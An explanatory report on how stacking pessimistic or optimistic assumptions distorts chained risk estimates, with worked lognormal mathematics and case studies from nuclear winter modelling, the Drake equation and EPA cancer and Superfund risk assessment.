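# Stacking pessimistic assumptions in chained catastrophe models

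## How a chained catastrophe estimate is built

A chained model is an estimate that passes a result through successive steps, called links, each with its own uncertain input. Analysts use chained models for catastrophes that have never happened. With no past cases to count, they must estimate the pieces and multiply them together. Stacking means choosing values that lean the same way, all high or all low, at several links. Stacking high values at every link can make the product far more extreme than any single input, and stacking low values can make it just as wrong in the other direction.

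Much of the argument about stacking concerns nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the Earth for years after a nuclear war. In August 2022, climate scientists at Rutgers University, the University of Colorado Boulder and partner institutions estimated that more than 5 billion people would die of hunger after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia (CU Boulder, *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds*, 2022). Critics believe such estimates result from pessimistic assumptions at one step after another.

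### Why analysts cannot simply count

The simplest way to estimate the risk of an event is from how often it has happened. Martin Hellman, writing on the odds of nuclear war, compared each year of the deterrence era to a coin toss in which heads means war. When he wrote, all sixty-six tosses had come up tails. This is weak evidence for telling a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, because a run of sixty-six tails would occur about 52% of the time at the higher risk and about 94% of the time at the lower. Hellman's remedy is probabilistic risk analysis, which also uses information about what happened within each year. For example, an analyst can learn about the early steps towards war from a crisis that stopped short of it.

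There is even less evidence for the cooling that might follow a nuclear war. The closest thing to a full test came in 1945, when American air raids burned 461 square kilometres in 69 Japanese cities, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in about six months. Robock and Zambri (2018), in *Did smoke from city fires in World War II cause global cooling?*, looked for a drop in temperature but could not formally detect one, because the amount of smoke, the sunlight readings and the temperature readings were all too uncertain. They add that this does not invalidate the theory, since a nuclear war would produce much more smoke. That is reasonable, but it means the theory has not been tested from start to finish.

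### From detonation to famine

The chain for nuclear winter runs roughly as follows.

1. Some number of warheads explode over some mix of cities and military sites.
2. Heat and blast start fires. Where there is enough to burn, and little wind, these may merge into a firestorm, a stationary mass fire that draws air inward and drives a strong rising column.
3. The fires turn part of their fuel into smoke. The part that matters most for the climate is soot, or black carbon, the particles that absorb light. Researchers count it in teragrams (Tg), and one teragram is a million tonnes.
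4. The smoke rises, a process called lofting. In the lower atmosphere rain and settling remove it within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years.
5. Soot at that height absorbs sunlight, so the surface below gets colder and, on the whole, drier.
6. Harvests shrink.
7. People starve, in numbers that depend on food stocks, on trade and on what governments do.

Several of these steps have smaller steps within them. In *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, Hess (2020) describes how the Rutgers and Colorado scientists estimated the soot from a war with a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs. He lists eight factors that go into the estimate before anyone runs a climate model, including population density, fuel per person, the area each fire burns, the fraction of fuel that burns and the amount of soot lost to rain.

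In a simplified estimate, a hundred fires each burn 13 square kilometres, the area that burned at Hiroshima, and each square metre holds 100 kilograms of burnable material (the fuel loading). That makes 130 million tonnes of fuel. If half of it burns (the combustion completeness) and each kilogram burned releases 20 grams of soot (the emission factor), the fires emit 1.3 million tonnes (1.3 Tg) of soot. Rain then removes a fifth, the share that the Rutgers and Colorado group assumes, leaving about 1 Tg. The fuel loading, completeness and emission factor are round numbers chosen for illustration, and doubling any one of them doubles the result.

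*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025) maps the whole chain most thoroughly. Congress ordered the study in the defence authorisation act for 2021, and it was written by a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. The study's "causal pathway" groups the steps into six stages: how the weapons are used, fire and emissions, the rise and fate of the smoke, the physical Earth system, ecosystems, and society. The committee drew arrows in both directions between some parts because they feed back on one another, so "chain" is a simplification.

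The National Academies committee did no quantitative modelling. It described four scenarios, from a single detonation to a war with 2,000 warheads, but gave no outcome, such as a death toll or a temperature, for any of them. Its mandate excluded radioactive fallout. The committee concluded that uncertainty "increases monotonically and accumulates" along the pathway, and judged it relatively greater for fire and emissions and for the late stages that involve human behaviour. Because direct observations are scarce, the committee used wildfires, volcanic eruptions and historical famines as stand-ins, which it called inherently imperfect.

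Uncertainty can accumulate along the chain without biasing the estimate, because the range can widen at every link and still stay centred on the right value. Stacking pessimistic assumptions biases the estimate by moving that centre. Early errors also don't always grow along the chain. The committee notes that the loss of sunlight may stop rising in proportion to the smoke once the smoke is thick enough. Past that point, a twofold error in the amount of soot would change the light by much less than a factor of two.

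The committee's main proposal was a set of organised comparisons between models, in which the lower and upper bounds from each stage become inputs to the next. That should help researchers find out which links matter. The results would need careful reading, though, because if every stage calculates its upper bound from the previous one, the top of the final range combines the upper bounds of all the stages and is much less likely than "upper bound" suggests.

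### The groups behind the numbers

Three research groups recur in this dispute. The Rutgers and Colorado group, whose leading figures include Alan Robock and Owen Brian Toon, finds that nuclear war could cause severe cooling and mass famine. The group uses a climate model from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a US civilian laboratory, and UCAR's *Nuclear war would cause global famine* (2022) also credits a scientist there. Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated a hundred-bomb war between India and Pakistan that the first group had also studied. Their paper, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), reported no nuclear winter, because most of the soot stayed low enough for weather to remove it. Wagman, Lundquist, Tang and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, also a weapons laboratory,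 found either no global effect or about four years of cooling, depending on how much fuel burned, in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020).

In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025), a historian who sides with the university scientists, argues that scientists' positions follow their employers, with the weapons laboratories on the reassuring side. Livermore's result does not fit that pattern well. Critics of nuclear winter suspect bias on the other side, complaining that its main proponents have campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades. Such suspicions are a reason to check the inputs, but they don't establish what any input should be.

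### Sizes and likelihoods

The soot calculation multiplies quantities to get a mass in teragrams. Another kind of chain multiplies probabilities to get a likelihood. The analyst splits an event into stages, estimates the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones have happened (a conditional probability), and multiplies these to get a decomposed estimate. In *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stan Pinsent puts the chance of a large nuclear war at around 10% per century and the chance of a nuclear winter at 1.9% per century, which implies that roughly one such war in five would cause a nuclear winter. Some estimates of catastrophe from AI take the same form with more stages.

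The two kinds of chain go wrong in different ways. In a chain of quantities, an estimate such as fuel loading can be several times too high, which makes the product too high by the same factor. In a chain of probabilities, no factor can exceed 1, so each added stage either lowers the answer or leaves it unchanged. An analyst who lists many stages and slightly underestimates each one will arrive at a small number, even if each estimate is plausible. Each probability must also assume that the earlier stages have happened. A hundredth nuclear detonation is far more likely once two nuclear powers have fired on each other's cities than it looks from peacetime, so using the peacetime probability for that stage makes the product too low.

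One chain can also produce a number used in another. To get his one-in-five estimate, Pinsent first had to run a chain of quantities, from detonations to soot to degrees of cooling, many times with different inputs.

### High, low and conservative

Percentiles measure how high a value is relative to a distribution. A given percentile is the value below which that share of the distribution lies, so a quantity exceeds its 95th percentile 5% of the time. For example, Pinsent estimated the soot from a hundred small detonations by starting from the two rival camps' results and adjusting the Los Alamos figure downward. He took 0.0044 Tg as the 5th percentile and 5 Tg as the 95th, then fitted a lognormal distribution to them. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, which suits positive quantities that vary by multiples.

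The median, or middle value, is about 0.15 Tg. The mean, the average with each outcome weighted by its probability, is about 0.7 Tg, nearly five times as much, because a small number of very sooty outcomes pull it up. Both figures describe the same beliefs, but two people who each quoted a different one could think they disagreed about physics. An estimate well above the median therefore doesn't prove that someone stacked pessimistic assumptions. If harm is proportional to soot, the mean is the right figure for expected harm, and in a distribution this lopsided it is well above the median.

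In everyday speech a conservative estimate is a low one, but in risk assessment, and in this report, a conservative value is one chosen to overstate the danger rather than understate it. A model can have one conservative input and still understate the danger overall. For example, the Los Alamos scientists converted all the fuel that burned in their simulation into soot, which Reisner, Koo, Hunke and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, call an upper bound. They may well be right about that link, but their opponents object to the other links.

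### Two opposite accusations

Pinsent suggests that nuclear winter researchers may grossly overstate the cooling by making a pessimistic assumption at each stage. He points out that four inputs each only 50% too high would give five times the soot. In *Nuclear Winter*, the blogger Bean (2022) goes further, describing a "pile of worst-case assumptions". He lists six errors that he sees in a leading paper by Toon, Robock and Richard Turco, including too many warheads, targets picked for flammability and far too much soot reaching the stratosphere. He multiplies his six correction factors and concludes that the paper overstates the soot by a factor of 48 to 468.

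That table is itself a chained model. Bean reaches 468 by taking the top of every range at once, which is what he objects to in others, and 48 by taking the bottom of every range. Commenters on the post also dispute several of his factors. Pinsent conceded in a reply to a critic that he might be guilty of the same compounding in the opposite direction.

In a comment published in 2019, Robock, Toon and their colleague Charles Bardeen in effect accused Los Alamos of stacking assumptions that lower the estimate. They objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel, too much wind, too short a run, and no heat from water condensing in the smoke cloud, which would help the smoke rise. Each of these choices would tend to reduce the soot that gets high enough to matter. The Los Alamos scientists responded with new runs at higher fuel loads, said their winds were below the limit for a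 firestorm, defended the short run, and agreed that the missing heat needs more research.

Hess points out that the Rutgers and Colorado group and the Los Alamos group each set out to simulate the worst case for the same war. The Rutgers and Colorado simulation put 5 Tg of soot into the air between roughly 9 and 13 kilometres up, while in the Los Alamos simulation about 0.2 Tg rose above 12 kilometres.

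## What happens when high values are multiplied

Risk analysts call the effect of stacking high values compounded conservatism, or "creeping safety". Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, considered an analyst who sets every input at the same upper percentile, say the 95th, and multiplies them. If the inputs are independent, the result falls at a higher percentile of the risk than the 95th, sometimes a much higher one. The gap depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainty, and the percentile the analyst picked.

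If two independent inputs are lognormal and equally uncertain, their product exceeds the stacked value, which is the product of their 95th percentiles, about one time in 100. Multiplying the two one-in-20 chances gives one in 400, but that is only the chance that both inputs exceed their 95th percentiles. The product can also exceed the stacked value when one input is very high and the other is only fairly high. With five inputs, multiplying the chances makes the stacked result look several hundred times rarer than it is.

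### The compounding formula

If the inputs are lognormal, their product can be calculated exactly. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, notes that such models are widespread in risk assessment and can be solved with a desk calculator.

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. The logarithm of each input follows a bell curve, and the curve's standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures how uncertain that input is. A value's standard score, z, is the number of standard deviations its logarithm lies above the middle of the curve. The median has a score of 0 and the 95th percentile a score of 1.645.

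An analyst who sets every input at score z moves the logarithm of each one up by z × σ. The logarithm of the stacked product therefore lies above its middle value by z times the sum of the sigmas. The true product is also lognormal, but its own sigma is smaller than that sum, because a high draw at one link often meets a low draw at another and the two partly cancel. For independent inputs the squares of the sigmas add, so the sigma of the product is the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing the distance by this sigma gives the position of the stacked product in the true distribution:

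standard score of the stacked product = z × (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

The numerator is larger than the denominator whenever at least two inputs are uncertain. Multiplying values above the median therefore puts the product at a higher percentile than the inputs, and multiplying values below the median puts it at a lower one. If every input is at its median, z is 0 and the product is also at its median, however long the chain.

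For n inputs, the fraction is largest when all the sigmas are equal, and it then equals √n. In that case, three inputs at the 95th percentile give a score of 1.645 × √3, or 2.85, which is about the 99.8th percentile of the product. Five give 3.68, about the 99.99th. A single input would exceed its 95th percentile one time in 20. The true product would exceed the product of the 95th percentiles about one time in 450 with three inputs, and about one time in 8,500 with five.

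### Five uncertain links

Suppose a chain has five independent, moderately uncertain lognormal inputs, each with a 95th percentile three times its median. An analyst who sets all five at the 95th percentile gets 3⁵, or 243, times the product's median. The true 95th percentile of the product is 3 raised to the power √5, or about 12 times its median. To get that result, the analyst would set each input at about its 77th percentile, which is only 1.6 times its median.

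Smaller overestimates also compound, as in Pinsent's example of four inputs that are each 50% too high. With the spread used here, a value 50% above the median would be at about the 73rd percentile, which is not extreme, but the product of four such values would be at about the 89th.

*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares two measures of the overshoot. One is the percentile at which the stacked product falls, here the 99.99th. The other is a ratio, F, which is the stacked product divided by the actual value at the chosen percentile of the risk. Here F is 243 divided by roughly 12, or about 21.

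A stacked product can be at an extreme percentile even when F is small. If the 95th percentile of each input were only 10% above its median, the product would still be at the 99.99th percentile, because the formula depends on the relative sizes of the sigmas, not their absolute sizes. But the product would be 1.61 times the median, and the true 95th percentile would be 1.24 times the median, so F would be only 1.3. A critic who reports that an estimate is at the 99.99th percentile has shown that it is improbable, but not that it is far off.

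Cullen also worked through five published analyses that used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each input and multiplies the values to build up a distribution of results. Conservatism compounded dramatically in some of the analyses and less so in others. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* examines the same problem in the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites.

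Stacking can also make the plausible range too wide, when an analyst multiplies all the low values to get the bottom and all the high values to get the top. In *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations*, Grilo (2024) considers three independent lognormal inputs, each with a 95th percentile 100 times its 5th. Multiplying the ends gives a range that spans a factor of a million, but the product's 95th percentile is only about 2,900 times its 5th.

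Bean's correction table for nuclear winter has this problem. If his six ranges were independent and equally wide, the matching range for the total would run from about 94 to 239 instead of 48 to 468. Its centre would still be about 150, so the narrower range doesn't show whether his individual corrections are right.

### Medians undershoot the mean

The obvious remedy for stacking is to multiply the medians. For lognormal inputs, this gives the exact median of the product, which is lower than the mean, or expected value.

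The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). Each of the five inputs in the example has a σ of 0.67, so its mean is 1.25 times its median. Most analysts would ignore a difference of that size at any one link. Over five links, the ratio grows to 1.25^5, or about 3, so multiplying the five medians gives about a third of the expected harm.

About 44% of that mean comes from the worst 5% of outcomes, those more than 12 times the median. Outcomes above the stacked figure of 243 times the median contribute little more than 1%. A defender of a high estimate can therefore cite the skew to justify an expected value of 3 times the median, but not the stacked figure, which is 80 times as large.

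An easy correction for independent inputs is to multiply their means, since the product of the means equals the mean of the product whatever shape the distributions have. The result is still a single number, so it doesn't show how wide the range of possible values is.

### One dominant input

Multiplying high values exaggerates the result less when one input is much more uncertain than the rest. Suppose the 95th percentile is 100 times the median for one input and 1.25 times the median for each of the other four. Multiplying all five 95th percentiles gives 244 times the median, almost the same as before. But the true 95th percentile of the product is now about 102 times the median rather than 12, and the multiplied figure sits at about the 97.5th percentile rather than the 99.99th. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from one input, so low values of the other four can do little to offset a high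 value of that one, and using the 95th percentiles of those four raises the result by a factor of only 2.4.

In this lopsided chain, the mean is also about 52 times the median. Two chains with the same number of links and nearly the same stacked product can therefore need quite different assessments. The stacked product of 243 greatly overstates the expected value in the chain with five equally uncertain links, while 244 is less than five times the expected value in the lopsided chain, where most of the argument should be about a single link.

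Counting the cautious assumptions in a model is a poor way to judge it, because four cautious values at well-measured links may matter less than one at a link where published figures differ a hundredfold.

### Inputs that move together

The results so far assume that the inputs are independent, which is often doubtful in a physical chain. More fuel on the ground, for example, can produce both more smoke and a hotter fire that lifts the smoke higher. The way an analyst estimates the inputs can also make their errors dependent. If the same faulty survey supplies two inputs, both are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

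When high values tend to occur together there is less cancelling, so a stacked product is less extreme than it looks. For n equally uncertain lognormal inputs, where each pair of logarithms has the same correlation ρ (rho), the standard score of the stacked product becomes

z × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The formula gives the earlier result, z × √n, when the correlation is 0, and z when it is 1. At a correlation of 1, the inputs rise and fall together, so multiplying their 95th percentiles gives exactly the 95th percentile of the product. The table applies the formula to the five-input example, with values given as multiples of the median.

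| Correlation between each pair of logarithms | Percentile of the stacked product (243) | True 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99th | 12 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 99.7th | 27 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 98th | 70 | 28 |
| 1 | 95th | 243 | 264 |

Even modest dependence between inputs changes the numbers that matter for decisions. At a correlation of 0.5, the stacked product is still unlikely, but it is 3.5 times the true 95th percentile, compared with 21 times when the inputs are independent. Multiplying the means also becomes inaccurate, giving 3 when the true mean is 28.

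With full dependence, the mean is higher than the stacked "worst case" because a lognormal distribution has no maximum, and a few enormous outcomes raise the average above the 95th percentile. Real inputs often do have a maximum; a fire, for example, cannot burn more than all of its fuel. The last row is therefore a limit rather than a realistic forecast.

Correlation between inputs matters more in longer chains, because two inputs form one pair while five form ten. With two of the example's inputs, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 moves the true 95th percentile from 4.7 to 6.7 times the median. With all five, it moves from 12 to 70 times the median. *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment* (Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg, 1995) found that the effects of correlation were relatively small overall when adding, multiplying and dividing pairs of variables with four different shapes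 of distribution. Earlier researchers had found the same for lognormal products, unless both the correlation and the variances were large. But the 1995 paper studied only two variables at a time, so its finding does not carry over to long chains of uncertain links.

Bukowski and colleagues found that the choice of distribution could matter more than correlation, and stacking illustrates this. If five independent inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and each is set at its 95th percentile, the true product exceeds the stacked one about one time in 134,000, compared with one in 8,500 for lognormal inputs. The formula's percentiles therefore depend on the assumption that the inputs are lognormal.

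Dependence can also narrow the range. If areas with more fuel burned less completely, high values of one input would tend to meet low values of the other, and assuming independence would make the range too wide. *Ignoring correlation in uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in life cycle assessment*, a paper on estimating a product's environmental impact from manufacture to disposal, finds that leaving correlation out can either overstate or understate the variance of the result, and that analysts can predict which with only a little data. Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, had already derived expressions to help analysts judge when they can safely leave correlation out.

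A single correlation coefficient may not be enough to describe how two inputs vary together. Two pairs of inputs can have the same overall correlation but differ in how often their extreme values coincide, which matters most for a catastrophe. *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment* (1999) compared the method that most analysts used with alternatives based on copulas, functions that combine separate distributions into a joint one. The choice of method could substantially affect the output.

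### When nobody knows the dependence

Analysts usually have some data on each input but very little on how the inputs vary together, so they commonly assume independence. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* reports that toxicologists generally assume their safety factors are independent and regard this as cautious enough. The table suggests that it is not cautious enough when the dependence is positive, because independence gives the lowest 95th percentile and the lowest mean of the four rows.

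Insurers face a similar problem when they add up claims that might arrive together. Dhaene, Denuit and colleagues (2002) warn that assuming independence may underestimate the probability of large total claims when risks are positively dependent. They describe assuming full dependence (comonotonicity) as a conservative choice when the actuary does not know how the risks depend on each other. In a chained model, assuming full dependence amounts to multiplying the 95th percentiles. Stacking is therefore defensible if the analyst presents the result as what would follow if all the inputs moved together, and not as a likely outcome.

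Some forms of dependence can make a given percentile even higher than full dependence does. If two inputs from the example move in lockstep, the 95th percentile of their product is 9 times the median. If they instead enter their top 5% on the same occasions, but the highest values of one within that range coincide with the lowest of the other, every product on those occasions is at least 13.7 times the median. The 95th percentile is therefore at least that high. This arrangement is contrived, but the separate distributions don't rule it out.

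*Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) criticises both worst-case analysis and Monte Carlo simulation. Toxicologists widely regard worst-case analysis as flawed because its conclusions are often strongly biased, while Monte Carlo simulation can be too optimistic when the analyst has no information about correlations. The paper recommends dependency bounds analysis, which calculates limits on the distribution of the result without making unsupported assumptions about dependence, but produces a wider range. The US Environmental Protection Agency's conditions for Monte Carlo studies are less demanding. Analysts must discuss whether moderate to strong correlations exist and account for their effects.

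In a dispute like the one over nuclear winter, both sides have to justify their assumptions about how the inputs are related. A critic who multiplies the inputs' low probabilities together is assuming that the inputs are independent. A defender who replies that they are correlated has to show that they are, and how strongly, because a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.2 changes the mean by a factor of nearly four.

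### The Drake equation

Multiplying best guesses can mislead even if none of them is biased high or low. One example is the search for extraterrestrial life. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. Arguments about this puzzle, the Fermi paradox, often use the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The factors are the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the share of habitable planets that develop life, the share of those that develop intelligent life, the share of intelligent civilisations that become detectable, and how many years they remain detectable.

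Most people who use the Drake equation put in a single number for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this practice creates the paradox. The paper starts with a simplified model that multiplies nine factors to get the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best single guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10^44.

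They then drew each factor at random from its range instead. The galaxy came out empty 21% of the time.

Both calculations give the same average of 100 civilisations, so using single guesses did not bias the mean, but it hid the spread around it. About 82% of random draws give a probability below one in a billion, and the median draw is roughly one-eleventh of that. A minority of draws, in which nearly every factor is close to 0.2, raise the average. The median of the product is lower than the product of the medians here because these inputs are not lognormal. The single guesses are safe for estimating the average number of civilisations, but the probability they give for an empty galaxy is wrong by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

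Published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy according to the Drake equation, ran from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them were above 100. Sandberg and colleagues made new estimates by picking a published value at random for each factor in the equation and multiplying. The median was 100 and the mean 53 million, yet 30% of the results were below one civilisation per galaxy. When they replaced the published values with their own ranges for each factor, the median fell to 0.32 and the share below one rose to 52%, while the mean was still 27 million.

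Most of the spread in Sandberg and colleagues' own version comes from one link, the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. They gave the underlying rate a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor fixed at the most optimistic published value, the probability of fewer than one civilisation per galaxy was 41%. The 52% figure therefore depends heavily on a judgement about chemistry that others may not share. The 30% figure avoids that judgement, but it treats disagreement among past authors as a measure of scientific uncertainty, and the team thinks those authors were overconfident. The team also treated the factors as uncorrelated. It tested two possible sources of correlation, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found a modest effect.

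Their last step was to update the estimates on the fact that no one has detected another civilisation. Evidence about the product of a chain does not affect all the inputs equally. The median estimate for the share of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on which kind of search they assumed, while the median lifetime of a civilisation fell by a factor of two at most. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, an observation that the product is lower than expected reduces the expected logarithm of each input in exact proportion to the square of its sigma. In the example above, where one input was uncertain by a factor of 100 and four by a factor of 1.25, the most uncertain input would take 99% of the total correction.

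## When regulators stack cautious assumptions on purpose

American regulators have long chosen high values on purpose at several links in the chain. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidelines on cancer risk in 1986, it aimed for a "plausible upper bound" on the danger from a chemical, a figure that the true risk would almost certainly not exceed, rather than a best estimate. It held that government should err on the side of safety when the science is uncertain. Analysts soon began to measure how much the caution compounded and to argue over whether that was a mistake.

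### How the EPA built a cancer estimate

Most chemicals had no usable human data, so analysts usually started with data from rats and mice given very high doses. According to the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, the EPA used data from the sex, strain and species that reacted most strongly, and often counted benign tumours along with malignant ones.

The analysts then had to estimate the risk at the much lower doses that people encounter. Regulators usually worry about lifetime risks of 1 in 10,000 or less, which are too small to observe in a few dozen animals, so analysts have to choose a curve that extends the high-dose results downwards. The EPA chose one in which risk is proportional to dose at low doses. In most of the alternatives, risk falls faster than dose. The agency also used the steepest slope consistent with the data at 95% confidence,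 rather than the slope that fitted the data best.

The EPA also had to choose how to convert a mouse's dose to a person's, and it scaled by body surface area rather than weight. If risk depends on dose per kilogram, a person who weighs 2,000 times as much as a mouse needs 2,000 times the dose to run the same risk. If it depends on dose per unit of surface area, the person needs only about 160 times the dose, so the same exposure looks about 13 times as dangerous.

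The last step was to estimate exposure, which meant working out how much of the chemical a plant released, how it spread, and how much of it people took in. Some calculations assumed that a person spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. Multiplying the exposure by the risk per unit of dose gave the final estimate.

Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), put sizes on several of these choices.

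| Step | Cautious choice | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Early figures for benzene from one type of chemical plant | About 5 times the EPA's own final figure |
| Spread through the air | Pittsburgh weather, which often keeps pollution near the ground | More than 50% too high on average, according to the industry |
| Risk at low doses | Risk proportional to dose | Often hundreds or thousands of times the alternatives |
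| Fit to the data | 95% upper limit on the slope | Usually 2 to 3 times the best fit |
| Animal to human | Surface area, not weight | About 13 times for mice, 6 times for rats |

With mouse data, the last two choices alone raise the estimate by a factor of 26 to 39. Decision analysts who studied perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, tried two options at each of three steps: rat or mouse data, scaling by weight or surface area, and a linear or nonlinear curve. The highest resulting risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that nobody could tell which combination was right, but they object that the standard procedure always picked the one with the highest estimate. Because the choices were between rival theories with no agreed probabilities, nobody could say what percentile the result represented.

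### Overshooting at Superfund sites

Percentiles are easier to work out for habits that vary from person to person, such as how much tap water people drink. At Superfund sites, the EPA had decided that after a clean-up no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argued that the agency's instructions demanded far more protective clean-ups than this because they combined cautious values for separate exposure factors. For example, if an assessor set three independent, equally variable lognormal factors at their 95th percentiles, only about one person in 450 would exceed the calculated exposure, compared with the one in 10 or 20 the EPA would accept.

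Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, compared risk estimates based on the EPA's cautious parameter values with estimates based on mean values at 141 sites. The cautious estimates were 27 times as high. With mean values, clean-up would have become discretionary at more than 40% of the sites that required it. If the inputs are independent, the official figures were therefore roughly 27 times the expected risk. But the comparison can't detect an error that both calculations share, such as a missing source of exposure.

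### Distorted priorities

Nichols and Zeckhauser worried less about overestimating risks than about overestimating some more than others. If every estimate were ten times too high, regulators could still rank the risks correctly. But the overestimate grows with the number of uncertain steps, so poorly understood risks look worse than well-measured ones of the same size.

They give the example of two chemicals, A and B, where A is truly twice as dangerous as B. If the assessment overstates A's danger by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are substitutes, as competing pesticides can be, a regulator who bans B will increase the number of cancers.

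One real example is the EPA's 1985 decision to cut the amount of lead in petrol. Critics warned that the change would put more benzene, a carcinogen, into the fuel. The EPA's benzene estimate started from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million, extrapolated in a straight line to a few parts per billion, and applied the result to the whole US population. Its estimate of deaths from lead covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data came from them, so the two figures were not comparable. The case is good evidence that the method skewed the numbers, but not that it led to a bad decision. Even the cautious method gave fewer than four benzene cases a year from service stations, against a possible 5,000 deaths a year from lead, and further analysis suggested that the rule would reduce benzene emissions overall.

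Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed that regulators use the expected value instead. If scientists give a 90% chance to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance to a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the cautious figure and nearly twice the most likely one. A society that particularly dreads cancer can spend more to prevent each case without inflating the estimated number of cases.

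### The defence of caution

Finkel, in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), agreed that uneven caution distorts rankings, and added that it discourages research. A company has little reason to pay for another animal test if the regulator will use only the worst result. But he thought the critics had misjudged how cautious the estimates were overall.

He pointed out that some of the standard assumptions can understate risk. For vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer in humans, a straight line drawn from the high-dose animals gave a potency one-ninth of that from the low-dose animals. The body converts vinyl chloride into a more dangerous substance, but the enzymes that do this reach their limit at high doses, so the high-dose results understate the risk per unit of dose at lower doses. Using the most sensitive of four rodent groups (male and female rats and mice) is not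 necessarily cautious either, because humans may be more sensitive than any of them.

Assessments also left out whole routes of exposure. People may take in more of some chemicals from the vapour in a hot shower than from drinking the same water. The National Academies give the example of mercury from a smokestack, which may endanger people more through the fish they catch in a nearby lake than through the air.

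People also differ in how easily they develop cancer, but the standard method treated them as identical. Finkel's preliminary study suggested that about 5% of people are about 25 times as susceptible as the typical person. Because the distribution is so skewed, the average risk would be about seven times the typical person's, so an estimate that was right for the typical person would be much too low for the population.

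These arguments show that the cautious steps might offset omissions, but not that the two nearly balance. The best evidence on that comes from about two dozen substances, including cigarette smoke and chromium, with reasonable data on both animals and people. In a shorter version of his article, Finkel reports that one research group found cautious extrapolation from animals agreed fairly well, on average, with the cancer rates seen in humans. This comparison tests several links at once against real outcomes, which no one can do for nuclear winter. But it doesn't test the exposure estimates, which included some of the least realistic assumptions.

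Finkel also accused the critics of exaggerating the arithmetic. Some had multiplied the 5% chances together and concluded that an estimate built from five 95th percentiles had only a 1-in-3-million chance of being too low. He was right that this shortcut is wrong, but his own figure of about 1 in 500 is for three inputs. For five, the chance is about 1 in 8,500, so the stacked estimate is still very unlikely to be too low.

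His point about skew is stronger. In one of his examples, three lognormal inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction. The mean of their product is about four times its 95th percentile, so a regulator who used the true 95th percentile would understate the expected harm. But multiplying the inputs' 95th percentiles gives about 30 times the mean, compared with about two and a half times for their 90th percentiles.

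In 1994 a National Academies committee reviewed the EPA's methods and split over how cautious its standard assumptions should be. Finkel, a committee member, set out one side's view in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, so the paper is not an independent second opinion. It proposed that the EPA discard any model that knowledgeable scientists found implausible, adopt the most cautious of the rest, and describe the uncertainty in that model's inputs with distributions. The EPA would abandon a default when a consensus of scientists found persuasive evidence for an alternative.

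The main argument was that the two kinds of error do different harm. Overestimating a risk wastes money, while underestimating it leads to deaths, which the public plainly minds more. Similarly, a traveller who would rather be ten minutes early for a flight than ten minutes late allows for a long queue, even though there may be none. The other side of the committee wanted assessors to report central estimates and leave managers to add a margin of safety. The reply in the appendix was that managers can't choose a sensible margin unless someone first tells them how bad the plausible alternatives are.

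Underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it, which is a good reason to aim high but doesn't justify stacking. Finkel observed that choosing the 95th percentile of a risk amounts to treating an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate. By the same reasoning, an assessor who stacks three 95th percentiles treats it as about 450 times as bad, and one who stacks five as about 8,500 times as bad. These ratios come from the number of steps in the calculation, not from anyone's choice, so people exposed to a chemical whose risk calculation has many steps get stricter protection than people exposed to one whose calculation has few.

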